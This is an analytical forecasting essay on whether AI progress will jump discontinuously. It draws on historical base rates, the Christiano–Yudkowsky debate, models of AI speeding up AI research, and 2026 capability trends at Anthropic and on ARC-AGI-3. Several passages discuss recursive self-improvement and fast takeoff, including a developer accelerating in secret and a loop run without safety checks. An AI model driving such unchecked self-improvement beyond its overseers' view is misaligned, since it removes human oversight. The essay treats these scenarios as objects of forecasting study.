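Sudden investment is a better match for AI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the writer Scott Alexander, describes a model that Davidson published in January 2023. In the model, only a few adventurous investors pay for training at first, so the computing power used for it grows at its existing rate. At a moment called "wakeup", everybody realises how much AI matters and investment increases abruptly. This surge was still a prediction when Davidson published the model.

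If spending on AI surges early, there is less room for a later surge. Larger open projects would likewise shrink the lead of a secret government project. Sudden investment could cause a jump at human level only if investors held back until AI was close to that level. The Manhattan Project shows that a government can raise spending abruptly once it sees a reason, but before the project, little money had gone into the approach that worked.

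### Crowded fields

Paul Christiano's main argument for gradual progress would lower the estimate. He argues that if something is obviously very valuable, many people will try to achieve it, and that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual on most measures. He thinks nobody has given a good reason why AI should be an exception, though there were excellent reasons to expect nuclear weapons to be one. Arguments that an unforeseen invention will suddenly produce powerful AI apply equally well to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors, so if they were sound, history should contain many such jumps.

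A critic of this argument objected that whether a field counts as crowded depends on where we draw its boundary. Flight in general was fairly crowded by 1903, with balloons and airships, but powered flight in heavier-than-air machines was not. If a small group produced a jump with an unexpected technique, a defender of Christiano's view could always say afterwards that the field of that technique had been uncrowded. The same problem seems to arise with start-ups, because small companies regularly beat large ones in markets where many firms want the profits.

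Defenders replied that narrow fields should indeed be jumpier than broad ones, because independent jumps average out. But the important measure is the size of a jump relative to the world. A start-up can be worth a billion dollars within a few years, but at the time none had reached a trillion within a decade. Judging start-ups as a group also requires including the many that fail.

Averaging works only if no single discovery dominates. If a year's progress consists of 100 discoveries of equal value, each provides 1% of it. If one discovery is instead worth as much as the other 99 together, it provides half, however many people are working. The critic thought discoveries are this uneven in impact. He also suggested that smooth progress may cause crowding, because fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract more workers than fields that need one rare insight. If so, the large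 number of people working on AI is evidence about today's kind of progress but only weak evidence about the next kind.

Nobody has counted how often crowded fields jump. Grace lists as an open question whether trends are smoother when more effort goes directly into improving them. None of the six performance measures had a large jump, which fits Christiano's view. But because people work hardest on performance, this is largely the same evidence as the ratio of 0.45, so a forecaster who applies that ratio should make only a small further adjustment for crowding. The 1919 flight shows that competition does not always prevent a jump. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize and several teams were preparing to compete for it, yet the winner beat the record for ships by a factor of four.

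Citations offer another way to compare AI with other fields. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that a field whose progress comes in big lumps should also have citations concentrated on a few papers. In the research he cites, the number of citations a paper receives, divided by the average for its discipline and year, roughly follows a single curve, and only a tiny fraction of papers depart from it. If AI research were much lumpier than other research, its citations should be more concentrated too. The test is indirect, since researchers can cite a paper heavily because it is useful or fashionable, even if it didn't advance the field much.

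### Qualitatively new ideas

The critic's more constructive proposal was to divide progress into small improvements of existing technology and qualitatively new ideas. New ideas are much harder to predict, but their first versions are often only slightly better than what they replace, because people still have to work out many details. A new idea should therefore usually change the growth rate without causing a jump. Even without a jump, a forecaster who extends the old trend past that point will be wrong.

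Christiano largely agreed but thought that most new ideas start out worse than the old technology. In an important field, people notice a new approach and invest heavily in it well before it overtakes the old one. He gave solar power, digital computers, deep learning and early cars as examples. Anybody tracking the progress of both technologies can then predict when the new one will overtake the old.

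The length of the warning depends on how far behind the new approach starts. If the old approach improves twofold each year and the new one tenfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of five each year. A new approach that starts a thousand times worse would then take about 4.3 years to catch up, and one that starts ten times worse would take about 1.4 years. One gradualist in the debate expected the winning approach to be recognisable at least three years before it produced transformative AI.

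The critic saw reasons to expect less warning with AI than with other technologies. Programmers can turn an idea into a working product faster than engineers can, because existing software handles so many details. Much of the work of developing a product goes into building a user interface and making it work with other software, and a dangerous AI system might need neither. A technique can be far advanced in the laboratory while few commercial products use it, and the danger may come at the laboratory stage.

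New ideas don't always change the growth rate either. One commentator recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of S-shaped curves. Engineers needed a new idea each time the last one ran out, yet the trend stayed smooth. Another participant, thinking of algorithms for problems such as scheduling, guessed that about 10% of progress comes from big jumps. That is a little below the 16% of logarithmic progress that AI Impacts found in large robust jumps, although the two figures use different definitions of a jump and AI Impacts' collection is biased towards jumps.

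### A simple algorithm and a new paradigm

Many people who expect a jump think intelligence has a simple basis. People may discover a simple technology in very few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step could be enormous. AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. The argument therefore requires simplicity to be much more common among inventions that caused jumps than among the rest, and AI Impacts knew of no strong evidence that it is. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence proved exceptionally simple even among inventions and very simple inventions tended to cause jumps. The argument gives less reason to expect a jump if researchers already have the right algorithm and only need more computing power, since computing power usually grows smoothly.

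The most detailed recent version is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He does not expect large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, ever to become superintelligent. He thinks researchers will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's. As evidence that such an algorithm exists, he points to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units and seems to use roughly the same learning method throughout. The instructions for building the whole brain also have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small.

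Byrnes expects a much faster transition than the gradualists do. He expects that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. He thinks training a human-level system might need about one consumer graphics card.

Byrnes expects such a sudden rise because the new systems would not learn by imitating people. A language model becomes useful early because its training text contains so much human knowledge, but it then has difficulty going further. Byrnes compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Bringing such a program up to the level of a skilled human player takes a lot of work, and taking it far beyond that level takes very little more. Until a late stage, language models would be better at everything the new systems could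 do, so the new systems would attract little attention or money.

A gradualist might answer that speed, scale and copying could make up for AI's other weaknesses before it reaches human level, which would spread the progress out. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a specific bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further work, and he can't think of one. In a note added in July 2026, he also argues that the many small improvements in language models come largely from the models' reliance on data and computing power, so they are weak evidence about a brain-like system.

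Critics have answered that a simple algorithm can still take a long time to develop. About 30 pages are enough to explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers took many years to get from the first such models to today's systems. Developers can also usually combine a new method with imitation or with existing language models, which would make the change more gradual. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm, if it has one.

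Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs which could have happened many years earlier are rare in technologies with huge profit potential. His few examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He doesn't claim that AI has a feature that past jumps had in common. He describes a particular mechanism, and a forecaster can handle it by splitting the probability:

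chance of a jump = chance that he is right × chance of a jump if he is + chance that he is wrong × chance of a jump if he isn't.

If there is a 20% chance that he is right, and the chance of a jump is 80% if he is right and 4% if he is wrong, the total probability of a jump is 16% + 3%, or 19%. If the chance that he is right falls to 5%, the total is 8%. The historical frequency contributes about 3 points to the first total and 4 to the second, so most of the disagreement is about whether his account of intelligence is correct. In the essay, he doesn't defend one of the main premises of that account, the limits of language models.

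In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm but still expects little disruption to the trend. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a situation will probably last about as long again as it already has. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind language models, in 2017, nine years before he wrote. Lindy's law therefore gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule gives the same 25%.

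Alexander expects that the new paradigm would probably take over wherever language models stop improving, and that progress would continue at about the same rate. Developers have little reason to risk a new method while the old one still works, and when it fails they will try the alternatives they already know about. On this view, paradigm changes keep the trend going, as they do in Keller's account of chips.

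One of his supporting points could favour a jump. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and he says developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computing power, so they could quickly use a new method to train models the size of a human brain. If the method also needed as little computing power as Byrnes expects, AI could progress in months as far as language models did in years. Rivals with the same computers could match this progress once they learned the method.

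## Adjusting for AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems help engineers design later AI systems, so progress in AI could speed up further progress. Of the features that set AI apart, this one has the least precedent in the historical sample, where bridges, ships and explosives never helped engineers design their successors.

### How the loop works

1. A developer uses an AI system to do research, on top of the work of its human staff.
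2. The extra research yields better software, meaning better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using a finished model.
3. With better software, the same computers can run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones.
4. Those researchers find the next improvement.

Computing power can stay fixed throughout, so the loop does not have to wait for new chip factories.

Each doubling of software doubles the research that the computers can do in a day. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of software needs 1.41 times as much new effort as the one before (2^½ = 1.41). The AI workforce is twice as productive by then, so the doubling takes 71% as long as the one before (1.41 ÷ 2). If r is ½, each doubling needs four times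 as much new effort and takes twice as long (4 ÷ 2). Software progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

These figures assume that twice the labour does twice the research. In practice researchers working side by side duplicate each other's work, and they all need computers for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this with a second number, p:

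next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

In the simple case above, p is 1. Under their median assumptions, it is about 0.3, which makes both speedups and slowdowns gentler.

They start the loop when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but a simple economic model turns it into only a 15-fold speed-up in software progress, because of the same two limits. Surveys of AI researchers implied 10-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, since weaker systems will probably have made some of the easy gains already. They take software to have been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up brings the first doubling down to 11 days. Holding r fixed from then on gives:

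| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 days | 4 days | 75 days |
| 1 | 11 days | 11 days | 114 days |
| ½ | 11 days | 74 days | 346 days |

At the recent pace, ten doublings would take 30 months. Even the loop that is running down completes them in under a year, because it keeps some of the initial eightfold speed-up for a long time. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out a runaway loop, but not a year of very fast progress.

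### Fast growth, not a jump

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) bases its case for the loop on ordinary software improvements feeding back into research, with no sudden leap in capability. Measured in years of progress, the results are modest. If AI made three years of progress in one year, it would be two years ahead of its old trend. Ten years of progress in one would put it nine years ahead, short of the ten that AI Impacts requires, and that lead would come from many separate improvements. If a developer released a new system every four months, a tripled pace would add about eight months to its lead over the old trend with each release.

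The loop should therefore adjust the base rate for sharp changes in growth rate, which was very roughly 10% for an ordinary technology, rather than the 8% for large robust jumps. Its likelihood ratio for a jump as defined is close to 1, so it barely changes that probability. The main exception is secrecy. If a developer progressed at ten times the usual rate for a year, kept this secret, and then released the result, outsiders would see progress jump nine years ahead of the earlier trend in a day.

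### The objection that loops are common

AI Impacts argues that many processes feed on themselves, but hardly any speed up enough, for long enough, to dominate. Economic research supports this. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, past discoveries help with new ones too little to sustain growth, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 expert workshop, some researchers similarly regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The existence of a feedback loop in AI should therefore, on its own, barely change the estimate.

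AI Impacts named two findings that could make the argument strong: a good reason to expect the loop of AI speeding up AI research to be unusually fast and persistent, and a quantitative model, based on the current relationships between the variables in the loop, that points to very fast growth in intelligence. The group knew of no such reason when it wrote its review. Researchers have since built the models, and the results depend on whether the models describe AI research today or after full automation.

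### Estimates of the loop's strength

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r starts from a study of image-recognition systems and then makes five adjustments:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency, compared with growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after training bring further gains | 4 |
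| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy gains that each new scale of hardware offered | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 and treat equal proportional steps in that range as equally likely, which places about 58% of the probability above 1. Their 60% chance that progress will accelerate after full automation therefore follows directly from the range they chose. The median is above 1 only because of the adjustment for techniques applied after training. Without it, the median would be about 0.8.

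Combining these ranges, Davidson and Houlden find a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are 40% and 10%. They assume that r falls steadily as software nears its limits, that nobody pauses to check the systems for safety, and that the recent paradigm continues. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

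Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and eight co-authors looked at the loop as it runs today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

return to research × extra research effort per point of AI capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms

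The first quantity plays much the same role as r. It equals 1 because algorithms and research effort have both been tripling each year. The third is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The second must then exceed 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to bring about 15% more research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the test would be whether switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

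Nobody has measured that directly. As a rough check, Cunningham's team took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 and spread it over the 16 points gained since February 2025, when the productivity benefit was not clearly above zero. That comes to 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of a little under 0.6. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

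The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI has sped up the company's labour by about 1.55 times, which would lower the loop's strength to about 0.2. But other inputs could raise the result. If AI software as a whole is improving tenfold a year, as one estimate listed by Cunningham's team has it, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold about 7% a point, so a gain of 9% would pass it. Against this, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold.

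The two estimates are compatible because Cunningham's team asks whether AI helps human researchers enough today, while Davidson and Houlden ask what happens after AI has replaced them. Cunningham's team expects each extra point to contribute more than the last, so the loop could cross the threshold before full automation.

The speed-up could also stall on whatever AI cannot yet do. Suppose two parts of training each use half the computing power and AI can help with only one. Making that part 100 times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5%, roughly a twofold gain, and further work on it adds almost nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic had met a similar limit by June 2026, with human review of code as the constraint. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that such friction will accumulate, and that more agents and computing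 power will bring more repetition, so in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Two members of Cunningham's team responded to such worries in a research note, METR (2026). They call their calibration "very loose" and do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Developers' figures on automated research

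Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working without human involvement. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI collaborates or leads in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work is at the top level.

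The share of research work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up progress. If AI made 26% of the work instant and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a preprint from October, also notes that AI doing more of the research does not establish that improvement has become sustained and autonomous. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), also from October, proposes a stricter test. Each system must help to build the next one, and each new system must either need less work than the last for an equal improvement or achieve more with the same resources. Anthropic's index does not measure whether AI systems meet these conditions.

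Most of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies doing it:

| Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Anthropic, from Slack and other internal records |
| Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Staff are 4 times as productive with Claude | Anthropic's staff, in a survey |
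| Internal coding takes 100 times its former share of research computing power | OpenAI |
| Technical workers are 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI | The workers themselves, in a METR survey |
| AI speeds up Anthropic's labour 1.55 times | Redwood Research, as an outside guess |

The companies' own safety judgements rely on similar evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic, whose models had outgrown most of its autonomy tests, based its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Independent checks may become easier, because Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators roughly the same access to its systems and data as employees have, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

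### From the evidence to a ratio

Davidson and Houlden's 60% is conditional on AI automating AI research, so it cannot serve as a likelihood ratio directly. A forecaster can split the probability instead:

chance of a tripled pace = chance of automation × 60% + chance of no automation × 10%

The 10% is the ordinary rate of sharp changes in growth. Dividing the result by that 10% gives the factor by which the whole argument changes the probability.

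| Chance that AI automates AI research | Chance of a tripled pace | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 25% | 3 |
| 60% | 40% | 6 |

A tripling is a low threshold compared with some past changes of pace, such as the fourteenfold one in superconductors. Davidson and Houlden give a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Using that figure, the middle row falls to 13% and its ratio to 1.3.

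Anthropic's figures bear on the first column. Suppose that a rise from 1% to 26% in six months is twice as likely if AI will automate the field as if it will stall. Then a 30% chance of automation becomes 46%, and the chance of a tripled pace rises from 25% to 33%. Because the company defined and measured the figure itself, a more cautious forecaster might use a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2, which gives a 30% chance of a tripled pace. The fourfold productivity and the 80% of code reflect the same trend inside the same company, so they add little evidence beyond the 26%.

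The finding that the loop is still too weak lowers the estimate only slightly, because most developers would be below the threshold at this stage whether or not they were heading for an acceleration. If 80% of those heading for one would still be below it, and 95% of the rest, the likelihood ratio is 0.84, which lowers the estimate from 25% to 22%.

Forecasters also answered a version of the question directly in a pilot study that METR published in August 2025. Experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8%. These estimates already include the effect of AI speeding up AI research, so anyone who starts from them should not multiply by a ratio for it again.

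## Updating on AI's own record of progress

The adjustments so far come from features of AI, such as its ability to help with research. AI's track record has its own likelihood ratio, and the first step in estimating it is to decide whether AI has already jumped.

### Chess, image recognition, Go and GPT-3

The longest good record of AI progress is in chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress at once. The only irregularity AI Impacts notes is a four-year jump in 2008, when a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. But the association had also moved some programs to a much faster computer. Other rating lists, which kept their old hardware, showed a jump about 120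 points smaller, so part of the 2008 jump came from the change in hardware.

AlexNet was a famous advance in image recognition, but there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with. The ImageNet contest, in which programs label pictures, began in 2010, and in its first two years every team got at least 25% of the labels wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend on the raw error rate, four on the logarithm of the error rate and six on its inverse. AI Impacts prefers the last two scales because halving a 2% error rate is probably harder than going from 50% to 49%. All three figures are based on a single year's improvement, from 2010 to 2011. If that improvement had been twice as large, the three-year jump would have been a one-year jump. AlexNet may have been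 a small jump, but two years of earlier results are too few to tell how small.

The board game Go comes closest to a ten-year jump. Paul Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. By his figures, Google DeepMind's best AlphaGo program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He lowered this figure because the new program used more computing power in play, and because matches between versions of one program exaggerate the differences between them. During the conversation, his estimate rose from five years ahead to about ten.

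Christiano attributed the size of the jump to how little effort had gone into Go before. Yudkowsky, arguing the other side, suspected that somebody had chosen a flattering measure after the fact, but Christiano pointed out that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014.

This explanation matters because AI Impacts said it would raise its estimate if recent AI progress included a substantial jump and people had already been working on the measure that jumped. Such a case would raise the estimate by more than adding one jump to the tally would, since it would also suggest that the popular expectation of AI jumps is well founded. Go arguably meets the first condition but not the second.

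The dispute over GPT-3 is whether a jump achieved by spending money should count. The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The largest language model before it, Microsoft's Turing NLG, had 17 billion, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion the year before that. Size had grown about elevenfold in a year, and GPT-3 was another ten times larger about four months later. At the old pace, that tenfold increase would have taken a little under a year, so GPT-3 was seven or eight months early.

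Shah thought GPT-3 was close to a textbook case of continuous progress. OpenAI had noticed that language models improved predictably with scale, spent more, and got the predicted result. Any jump was in spending, which forecasters can model separately. Another commentator replied that researchers' expectations don't matter, and that the test is how far GPT-3 lowered the best perplexity and how long it took to train. He is right under AI Impacts' definition, which still counts a jump that came from higher spending. But charts in the GPT-3 paper suggested to Sempere that the model's predictions had not jumped, and even its size was less than a year ahead of the trend.

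### Faster growth since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023.

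A separate analysis by Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, a pair of separate straight lines predicted best. The two lines can differ in height at the break as well as in slope, so the result is compatible with a jump combined with a faster trend.

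Any jump was small, though, and the lasting change was in the growth rate. In Epoch AI's data, the record score rose from 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 142.7 with o1 in December. At 8 points a year, that gain would have taken about nine months instead of three, so o1 was about six months ahead.

METR measures the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. This time horizon first appeared to double about every seven months. On METR's revised data, which Globaia charts, it has doubled every 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, because developers can increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small share of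 the total, but once the share is large it can grow only about as fast as the total.

Part of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the test. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and removed or modified some flawed tasks. When it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new test, progress looked faster than it had before.

The test also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, was at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55. That range spans 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at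 the recent pace, so the estimate could not reveal a jump equal to half a year of progress.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. The combined rate rose toward Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

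### Was Claude Mythos Preview off trend?

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, with more internal tests. To check for acceleration, it splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, notes on the model's system card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, give ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where the split fell. Most of the tests were also too easy for the model, which made its score less certain.

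The distance from the earlier trend line is easier to interpret. Anthropic's earlier models had gained 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was 1 point above the line, or less than a month ahead. If Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research, the next model should probably have been well above the line too.

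Several observers thought Mythos Preview was a one-off step. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests it was about five times as large, and a developer can't repeat such an increase with every release. Others suggested that Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index and was catching up, or that it tuned its models more to its own tests than to Epoch's.

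METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, gave a much better-informed estimate, because METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to scores of unreleased models. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index, the rate had risen from about 15 points a year to about 29, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

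In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the released models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the pace of progress. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue upward after the jump.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's models may have trailed the frontier in 2025, in which case 1.4 is nearer the truth, or other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, in which case 1.4 is too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more caveats, that the index covers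 tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Even so, a faster growth rate at one leading developer now looks more likely than not. Mythos Preview itself was a step of at most a few months' progress, which is too small to count as a jump in AI Impacts' sense.

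### ARC-AGI-3

The most dramatic rise of 2026 is on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best AI score was 0.5% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

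Whether this was a jump depends on the scale, as it did for AlexNet. In percentage points, the record rose about 7 a month until July and then 32.5 in 41 days. At the earlier pace that would have taken over four months, so Astra was about three months early. But a score between 0% and 100% can't follow a straight line for long. It has to start slowly, speed up in the middle and flatten near the top. Converting the scores to odds, as if they were probabilities of success, removes that effect:

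| Model | Date | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at release | March 2026 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The odds grew 86-fold in the first four months, or about threefold a month. At that pace they would have grown a further 4.5-fold or so by Astra's release, but they grew 3.9-fold, so on this scale Astra came slightly later than the earlier trend implied.

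Three results are a very short trend, and the models came from different companies. The software around a model also affects its score. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of a long task. The trend started low partly because designers of a new test pick problems that current systems fail. Nearly every such test will show a steep rise if AI is improving at all. I would treat the rise on ARC-AGI-3 as the effect of a short, bounded test.

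 ### What fourteen quiet years are worth

AI has gone from AlexNet in 2012 to 2026 without a clear large jump. To see how much that should lower the estimate, suppose a jump-prone technology has a 2% chance of a jump each year and an ordinary one has a 0.1% chance. The chance of 14 years without a jump is 0.98¹⁴, or 75%, for the first and 0.999¹⁴, or 99%, for the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.76.

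A forecaster who had given a 20% chance that AI was jump-prone would lower it to 16%. The chance of a jump in the next ten years would fall from 4.5% to 3.8%. Different assumptions move the ratio, but not always downward:

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Jump-prone rate of 2%, 14 years | 0.76 |
| Jump-prone rate of 5%, 14 years | 0.49 |
| Jump-prone rate of 2%, 70 years | 0.26 |
| Jump-prone rate of 2%, 14 years, but records would reveal only half of all jumps | 0.87 |
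| Jump comes only at a threshold that AI has not reached | 1 |

The third row counts from the start of AI research, but hardly anybody measured progress for most of those 70 years, so a jump could have gone unrecorded. The fourth row may still give the record too much weight, because a jump equal to a hundred years of progress is almost impossible on measures that double every few months.

The last row describes what many proponents of a fast takeoff believe. If AI behaves like any other technology until it can improve itself or act without people, both views predict ordinary progress until then, so the record can't favour either. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view seemed to make no short-term predictions about how AI would differ from other technologies. Yudkowsky agreed that he expected AGI to be different, but he didn't agree that the difference should already be visible in the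 trends.

Someone unsure whether a jump-prone AI could jump at any time or only at the threshold can give each version a 50% probability, which makes the combined ratio 0.88. Within the jump-prone view, the quiet years then raise the probability of the threshold version from 50% to 57%, because they count only against the any-time version.

One clear large jump in those 14 years would have been far stronger evidence than its absence, with a ratio of about 18 (25% ÷ 1.4%). AI Impacts says it has not examined recent AI progress especially closely. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a careful search would find a qualifying jump, the probability that AI is jump-prone rises from 20% to about 23%, because that possibility outweighs the evidence from 14 years without a known jump.

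### Better tests

The next few releases would give better evidence of whether Mythos Preview was a one-off step or the start of a faster pace. If it was a one-off step, Anthropic's scores should return to gaining about 15 points a year. If the pace has changed, they should gain about 29. Single scores are very uncertain (Epoch's range for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4), so it would take about six months for the gap between the two trends to equal the width of one such range.

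An article in the newsletter *Scheme*, summarised by Globaia, points out that a steady faster pace and a loop that keeps accelerating fit the present data about equally well. Their predictions for 2027 differ much more. A steady doubled pace would bring two years of progress at the earlier rate, or about 30 points, while forecasters at the AI Futures Project get four to five years, or 60 to 75 points, from their model of the loop. Both tests need scores from unreleased models on benchmarks hard enough that the best systems don't reach the maximum score.

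Neither test gives direct evidence about a jump at a threshold. A forecaster would have to look at what happens when AI takes over a whole piece of work. Anthropic sorts its model development into 378 kinds of task, and by August 2026 none was fully automated. Suppose the threshold view gives a 50% chance of an abrupt gain soon after the first important tasks are fully automated, and the gradualist view gives 5%. An abrupt gain would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the threshold view. The absence of one would have a ratio of 0.53, which is stronger evidence than 14 years of smooth progress beforehand.

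## How large the adjustments should be

Few forecasters state a likelihood ratio. Most name a historical starting point and then a probability for AI, and the strength of evidence they must have had in mind follows from the two:

implied ratio = final odds ÷ starting odds

Sempere, for example, started from a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump and gave AI 30%, which multiplies the odds by 3.9. He said he had no principled method for this step. He drew on his experience as a forecaster, mentioned GPT-3 as a possible jump, and thought further reflection might change the figure substantially. He also doubled the yearly chance of a jump, given that a technology ever has one, from 1% to 2%. Together the two changes raise the chance of a jump in the next ten years from 1.0% to 5.5%, which multiplies the odds by 6.

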